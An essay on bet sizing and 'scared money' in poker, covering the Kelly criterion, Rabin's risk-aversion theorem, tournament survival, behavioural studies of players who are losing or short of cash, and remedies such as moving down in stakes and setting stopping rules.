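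Two posts on the web forum LessWrong continued the argument in 2021. In *Kelly isn't (just) about logarithmic utility*, SimonM argued that the Kelly method follows from repeated betting, whatever the bettor's utility function. Bets that are too large can shrink a bankroll even when the bettor has an edge, as the 40% stake did on the 60/40 coin, and anyone whose bets compound has to deal with this.

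Abram Demski replied in *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* that repeating bets does not by itself justify the Kelly rule. Someone who wants the highest average wealth is right to stake everything every time, because the averages of independent bets multiply, so the best plan for two bets is the best one-bet plan done twice. This person will very probably go broke but, given what they want, has made no mistake. Arguments for Kelly based on the typical result assume that typical results are what matter. A rule that maximises the median, for instance, ignores how bad the worst 49% of outcomes are. Demski had hoped to show that a long series of bets pushes most cautious people towards log utility, but gave up after learning that under some other utility functions, too, the best policy is the same for one bet as for many.

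Demski seems to have the better argument about foundations, but the post still ends by calling Kelly a decent rule of thumb, because people's utility looks roughly logarithmic on other evidence. SimonM answered that people don't know their own utility function and need a way to bet repeatedly without going broke. A 2021 experiment, *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, gives some support to SimonM's emphasis on compounding. Its subjects chose roughly as log utility predicts when gains and losses multiplied their wealth, and came close to maximising expected value when gains and losses were added to it.

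So log utility is a sensible default for judging a bet, though a player can reasonably be more cautious than it implies, within limits.

### Refusals that wealth cannot explain

People who would fold Caro's hand at any bankroll can't defend this by saying they are just more careful than Dick or Harriet. The usual explanation of risk aversion is that an extra dollar matters less to a person the richer they are. *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, by the economist Matthew Rabin (2000), proves that if this is why someone refuses small favourable bets at every level of wealth, they must also refuse very favourable large ones. For example, if they always turn down a coin flip that loses $100 or wins $110, they must also turn down one that could lose $1,000, however much it could win.

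His reasoning applies to Caro's call. For a player who refuses it, a 40% chance of gaining $270 does not outweigh a 60% chance of losing $150. On average, then, each dollar gained is worth at most (0.6 × 150)/(0.4 × 270), or five-sixths, as much as each dollar lost. Since each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, a dollar at $270 above the player's present wealth is worth at most five-sixths as much as a dollar at $150 below it. If the player would refuse at every level of wealth, the value of an extra dollar must fall by at least a sixth with every $420 increase in wealth. If the player were $10,000 richer, an extra dollar would be worth little more than 1% of what it is worth now. The player would also have to refuse a coin flip that risked $2,100 to win a billion dollars.

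The problem arises even if the refusals stop above some level of wealth. Rabin considers someone who turns down a coin flip to lose $100 or win $105 whenever they have less than $350,000. With $340,000, this person would turn down a coin flip to lose $4,000 or win $635,670.

Samuelson had proved a similar result. He once offered a colleague a coin flip that would win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused but said he would gladly take 100 such bets. According to The Economist's *When does the case for long-term investment make sense?*, Samuelson could understand the refusal but was irked by the willingness to take 100. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), he proved that someone who would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth they might reach during the series should also refuse the whole series.

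Rabin accepts the theorem but thinks the refusal of the single bet needs explaining. The 100 bets earn $5,000 on average and have about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money. Under log utility, anyone with more than $200, which a professor presumably had, should accept even one of them. Rabin's explanation is that people feel losses more strongly than gains and judge each bet in isolation.

Economists have disputed how much this proves. Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, reports that Cox and Sadiraj replied that the difficulty arises only if utility depends on total wealth, not on the income from each bet. But *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* argues that similar problems affect many rival theories. Neither point justifies always folding. Cox and Sadiraj's reply may describe a player who does this accurately, but it leaves total wealth out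 of the decision, so the player can no longer defend the fold by citing a small bankroll, which is a good reason with $500 but not with $10,000.

### Survival in tournaments

Tournament players often fold to avoid being knocked out. In *Am I Too Tight?*, Greg Raymer, who won the World Series of Poker main event in 2004, thinks many of them count that danger twice. In his example, a player's chips are worth $1,000 if the player folds. Calling gives an even chance of having chips worth $2,500 or being knocked out with nothing, so it is worth $1,250 on average. That average already includes the loss from being knocked out, so a player who calculates it and then folds "to survive" is subtracting the same loss again.

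This is right if the figures are prize money. It can be badly wrong if they are numbers of chips, because the winner of a tournament collects all the chips but only part of the prize pool. Poker1's *Very bad poker tournament advice* gives typical prizes of 35% of the pool for first place, 25% for second and 15% for third. Suppose three equally skilled players remain, with equal stacks, and one of them bets everything. Each player's position is worth 25% of the pool. A player who calls and loses gets 15%. A player who calls and wins has two-thirds of the chips against one opponent, and so a two-thirds chance of first prize. That position is worth about 31.7%. Ignoring the small forced bets, the caller needs a 60% chance of winning to break even, compared with 50% in an ordinary game. Survival does have a value here, and it should be counted when converting chips into prize money. Raymer's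 advice to forget about survival goes too far for a player close to the prizes.

### Bad odds and a sum that has to be reached

The usual advice to a gambler with no edge is not to bet. The exception is someone who needs a particular sum and for whom falling short is about as bad as losing everything. Suppose a gambler has $500, must have $1,500, and can find only an even-money game with a 1% disadvantage. By Whelan's calculation, a gambler who stakes $5 at a time goes broke 98% of the time. The same formula gives 67% for $500 stakes. Smaller stakes mean more bets, so the gambler loses more to the house edge on average. Long odds help for the same reason. With $5 stakes and wins that pay 20 to 1, the gambler goes broke 71% of the time.

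In a losing game, a person who must reach a target has a better chance with bold bets than with timid ones, which may be the one sound reading of the saying as the old dice players used it. With an edge, small bets give the best chance. Even in the losing game, the gambler who stakes $500 at a time still fails two times in three and loses about $10 on average, so anyone who could manage without the $1,500 does better to keep the $500.

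## How money pressure changes play, and how to correct for it

Poker coaches have often seen players become timid when they are short of money. In *The Fear of Zero*, by the poker coach Tommy Angelo, a player called Larry has his fourth and last buy-in on the table at 10:30 p.m. He wants to play all night, but he has to leave if he loses these chips. When he gets a pair of jacks, a hand worth a reraise, he only calls, and he plays the next hands just as timidly. By 11:00 he has left. Angelo has often been in Larry's position and has made plenty of money from opponents who were in it.

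Larry is about to lose the last of the cash he brought, and a large part of his fear is that he will have to stop playing. He could feel this even with a good salary and savings at home. Angelo treats this fear separately from the fear of losing a whole bankroll, which he thinks is especially bad for professionals, who may have no other way to pay their bills.

Alan Schoonmaker, who coaches poker players on psychology, is more tentative in Card Player, writing that playing above a bankroll may lead to scared play because players can react to the danger of going broke without being aware of it. His column is mostly about people with too little fear, who ignore bankroll rules, go broke, rebuild in smaller games, move up too soon and go broke again. So a player can recklessly choose a game that is too big and then play timidly in it.

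This testimony is good evidence that money worries can make players timid, but it doesn't show how often they do. A coach will remember the frightened player who folded too much, but may not notice one who stays calm on a last buy-in, because that player looks like everyone else.

### What players do after losing

Records of online play mostly show players becoming bolder after losing. Smith, Levere and Kurtzman (2009), in *Poker Player Behavior After Big Wins and Big Losses*, found that experienced players typically changed their style after a big pot, and especially that they played less cautiously after a big loss. The economist Allison Schrager, quoted on the investment blog The Irrelevant Investor, seems to be describing the same research when she reports on more than 500,000 online hands. She says about two-thirds of the players were looser after a loss than after a win, meaning they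 were more willing to put in money to stay in a hand.

Smith and colleagues attribute the change to the break-even effect, in which people who are behind take more risk in the hope of getting back to zero. The idea comes from prospect theory, published in 1979 by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In this theory, people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, such as the money they started the evening with, and each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. So someone who is $150 down may bet another $150 on an even chance of getting back to zero rather than accept the loss, although the average result is the same.

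Eil and Lien (2014), in *Staying ahead and getting even*, found the break-even effect within single sessions. Frequent online players who were behind kept playing and played more aggressively. When they were ahead, they tended to reduce both their effort and their risks. Card Player's *Understanding Poker Errors Through Prospect Theory Part II* describes the same habit in players who leave a good game to secure a profit and stay in a bad one to avoid accepting a loss.

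A more innocent explanation for some of this is that a weak player who has lost everything in an ordinary cash game often leaves, which gives the winner a good reason to leave too. If the weak player wins instead, the loser has a good reason to stay. *Skill-Related Differences in Reference-Dependent Stopping* (Lambrecht, 2023; revised November 2025) avoids this problem by studying two-player tournaments on the website PokerStars. Both players pay the same entry fee and play until one has all the chips, and the next match is against someone else.

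Lambrecht studied the most active 1% of players in each of three sets of matches from the winter of 2016–17, and counted a session as over when a player took a break of more than an hour. Lambrecht then tested statistically, for each player, whether sessions ended more often when the player was ahead or behind.

| Matches | Players | Tended to stop when ahead | Tended to stop when behind | No clear tendency |
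|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.50, standard speed | 148 | 18.2% | 11.5% | 70.3% |
| $3.50, fast | 383 | 10.2% | 8.6% | 81.2% |
| $60, fast | 92 | 13.0% | 1.1% | 85.9% |

The test was strict enough that chance alone would put only about one player in a hundred in either group, so both tendencies are real. But most of these very active players showed neither clearly.

Players who tended to stop when ahead were more skilled than the rest and played more matches, but they did worse in matches they began while behind. In the simplest version of Lambrecht's analysis, their typical chance of winning fell from about 53.7% to 52.9%. Because a winning player's profit is small to begin with, this drop reduces average profit by almost a third, from 5.3% of the entry fee to 3.6%, if the website keeps 2% of the prize pool. Lambrecht estimates the fall in profit at roughly 30–50%.

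The fall is no longer statistically significant when only a break of more than two hours counts as the end of a session. Lambrecht suggests that a break of one to two hours may be enough for players to recover from their losses. Another possible explanation is that the effect is weaker than the main estimate implies.

### Being behind and being short of money

None of these studies tests the saying, because players who are behind are not necessarily short of money. Lambrecht chose very active players partly to avoid people who had stopped because they ran out of money. In a $1–$2 game with a $200 buy-in, a player who has lost $400 of a $6,000 bankroll still has 28 buy-ins, while a player who has just sat down with a last $200 has only one, despite being even for the session.

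The break-even effect predicts that the player with 28 buy-ins will take more risks. Its prediction for the other player depends on the reference point. That player may protect the $200 if the comparison is with having nothing, but may gamble to win the money back if it is with last month's $2,000.

Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016), in *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, tested the effect of being short of money more directly. They recruited 3,821 Americans with household incomes of $40,000 or less and randomly assigned each to take an online survey shortly before or after payday. The typical bank balance was $500 before payday and $730 after it in the first part of the study, and $1,000 and $1,500 in the second part, which used different people. People surveyed before payday had also spent less over the previous week.

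In the first part, participants chose one of six gambles, each with two equally likely results. The safest paid $28 either way. Riskier gambles paid more on average, up to $36 for one that paid either $60 or $12. Another gamble also averaged $36, but its two payoffs were further apart. Taking the sure $28 meant giving up as much as $8 on average. In the second part, some participants divided money between two investments whose payoffs depended on a coin toss. The researchers paid about one participant in ten according to their choices.

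People waiting for payday took slightly more risk in both parts, but the differences were not statistically significant. The result was similar among people under the most financial strain, including those who said they could not easily raise $2,000 in an emergency.

This is fairly strong evidence that a temporary shortage of money does not make people more cautious in general. It is weaker evidence about scared money, because the participants knew when their next payment would come and, unlike a poker player about to lose the rent, could not lose any of their own money. Carvalho and colleagues also point out that a shortage makes each dollar more valuable but might also make people more willing to gamble, and these two effects could have cancelled out. Nobody seems to have settled the matter by giving players random bankrolls and comparing how they play the same hands.

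### Paying too much to survive

The best experimental support for the saying comes from a bankruptcy game in *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment* (Oprea, 2014). Each subject controls an account whose balance moves at random, with a slight upward tendency, and chooses a ceiling for it. Whenever the balance rises above the ceiling, the subject keeps the excess as earnings. If the balance reaches zero, the account is bankrupt and earns nothing more in that round. Each round ends at a random moment, and the subject loses whatever is still in the account.

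A high ceiling makes bankruptcy less likely, but it leaves more money in the account to lose. Oprea found that subjects moved towards the most profitable ceiling when it also gave them a good chance of survival. When that ceiling meant frequent bankruptcy, they kept setting theirs too high and earned less. This continued over dozens of rounds, and changing the feedback and wording did not stop it.

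Ordinary risk aversion cannot explain this. According to Oprea's online supplement, the typical subject could have earned more on average, with less variation, by choosing a lower ceiling. Someone who cared only about safety would have set it at zero, taken the starting money at once and gone bankrupt. Loss aversion is also a poor explanation, because subjects who went bankrupt kept the money they had already withdrawn. Subjects seem to have valued survival for its own sake, even though anyone who went bankrupt started the next round with new money.

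That is close to Larry's fear of having to leave the table. But Oprea did not compare rich subjects with poor ones, so the result does not show that a small bankroll causes the fear. The mistake was also different from that of a scared player, who turns down good bets. In poker terms, the subjects kept too much money in the bankroll and paid themselves too little.

The difference between paper losses and settled ones may explain why losing can make people both bolder and more timid. Lambrecht cites experiments by Imas (2016) and by Merkle and colleagues (2021) in which people were more likely to go on taking risks after a paper loss than after one they had settled. A player who is down $400 and still at the table may feel that the loss is not yet final, while one who went home after losing $2,000 last month has had to accept it. If poker players react in the same way, which no one has shown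 at a poker table, the same person could start tonight's session timidly because of last month's losses and then play wildly after falling behind.

### Bad stakes without any fear

People can size their bets badly even when they have nothing to fear. Haghani and Dewey (2016), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. Participants were told in bold type that the coin came up heads 60% of the time. Most were students of economics and finance or young professionals at finance firms. Participants could keep their final balance up to a limit of $250, but they learned of the limit only when a bet could take them to it.

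The Kelly stake is 20% of the bankroll, and the average stake was 15%. With a limit on winnings, 15% would have been a sensible stake for every bet. In simulations by Haghani and Dewey, a player who always staked 10%, 15% or 20% had about a 95% chance of reaching the limit. Only 21% of the real players reached it, and 28% went bust. Their average payout was $91, compared with nearly $240 for steady betting.

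The damage came from switching between stakes that were too small and too large. Eighteen people bet everything on a single flip, some of them on tails. An average stake can hide these swings. Someone who bets 5% of the bankroll on nine flips and all of it on the tenth has an average stake of 14.5%, but also a 40% chance of losing everything on the tenth flip. Even without such extremes, a player who alternates between betting nothing and betting 30% grows the bankroll by only 0.7% per flip, compared with 1.9% for a steady 15%.

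Quite a few participants thought it best to raise their bets after losing. A player with $25 who bets $5 and doubles the bet after each loss has $10 left after two losses, which is not enough for the next bet of $20. Two-thirds of the participants bet at least once on tails, the less likely side, and those who did so most often were most likely to do it right after a run of heads. Having money outside the game can justify larger bets than the Kelly formula suggests, but it can't justify betting on tails.

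Knowing the Kelly formula doesn't help a bettor who doesn't apply it. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, April 2026) tested five AI models by having each bet through a simulated season of English football five times. All five lost money on average, from 8% of the bankroll for GPT-5.4 to 90% for Kimi K2.5. In 7 of the 25 runs, the model wrote code to calculate the Kelly stake but never used it for a bet. The models lost mainly because their predictions were less accurate than the bookmakers' odds, which no staking method could have fixed. Newer models have since appeared, so the losses may not reflect what AI can do now.

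### Signs of fear, and what to do about it

Signs of fear include calling with hands you should raise and folding to large bets much more often when money is short. Frequent folding alone is a poor sign, because good players fold a lot too. Card Player's *What Scientists Have Learned From Studying Poker Players* describes an analysis of 27 million online hands in which the biggest winners were "tight-aggressive" players, who enter few pots but bet strongly in them.

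To check for the second sign, a player can write down every large bet they face, with the size of the pot, their bankroll and their estimate of the chance of winning, recorded before they see how the hand ends. Away from the table, they can work out what each fold gave up on average and whether their bankroll justified it. A record of 25 such bets can be informative, because a player who folds to large bets 40% of the time in the long run would fold 18 or more times out of 25 only about once in 800 such samples. A high number of folds isn't necessarily a mistake, since folding often is correct against opponents who rarely bluff.

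These reviews can also lead a player to judge a correct fold a mistake. In University of Essex research, also described in Card Player, hold'em players overestimated their hands mainly when their chance of having the best hand was moderate or low. A 40% chance, as in Caro's hand, probably falls in that range. A player who decides afterwards that a fold was a mistake should check that the call would still have been profitable with a somewhat lower estimate.

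The evidence that reviewing hands improves play is weak. According to Card Player, Finnish researchers gave online players a set of poker decisions and asked how they thought about their losses. Among those who decided best, the more experienced tended to reflect on their losses with some detachment, while the less experienced dwelt on them. Experience may produce the detachment, or detached people may be more likely to keep playing. Another experiment by the same group gives a reason to review hands away from the table. Players decided worst when they had just imagined being betrayed by a partner and a pair of animated eyes was following their cursor.

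Rising stakes after losses are easier to detect. A player who keeps a record of each session can compare their stakes, length of play and results when behind and when ahead. Schoonmaker's questions in Card Player also help, especially how many times a player has gone broke and what they did differently afterwards. Someone who has gone broke several times and changed nothing probably has a problem with stakes, whatever their skill.

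Moving down to a smaller game is the remedy with the firmest support, but that support is a mathematical result about the risk of ruin. The claim that it also makes a frightened player braver rests on practitioners' experience. Angelo says that people need to feel financially secure at the table to play their best, and moving down is the quickest way to get more buy-ins from the same money.

Selling action has a similar effect. Other people pay part of a player's buy-in and receive the same share of any payout. If a player sells half at face value, Caro's call risks $75 of the player's own money to win $135. With a $500 bankroll and log utility, the call is then worth about −$1 instead of −$20, and it becomes worth making with a bankroll above roughly $555. Over many hands, selling half reduces the risk of ruin as much as doubling the bankroll would.

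A player who sells half of their action gives up half of the profit. Selling action is common among poker players, but there seems to be no study of whether it reduces fear. It might also make some players careless, since someone else covers half of each loss.

Stopping rules have indirect support. If players tend to play worse after losing, a rule that ends the session after a certain loss should save them money. A player who normally wins 5 bb per 100 hands but loses 5 bb per 100 when chasing losses saves 5 bb for every 100 hands the rule prevents. If their play doesn't get worse, the rule costs them 5 bb per 100 hands instead, so players can judge from their past sessions whether they need one. Among Lambrecht's players, those who tended to stop when behind did not earn significantly more than the others, although they were also less skilled. A break of an hour or two gives up less playing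 time, and the two-hour result suggests it might help.

Players also have to follow the rule once they are losing, which is when they least want to. Many enforce it by bringing only as much cash as they are prepared to lose, but that puts them in Larry's position when their last buy-in goes on the table. Bringing four buy-ins and going home after losing three is probably better.
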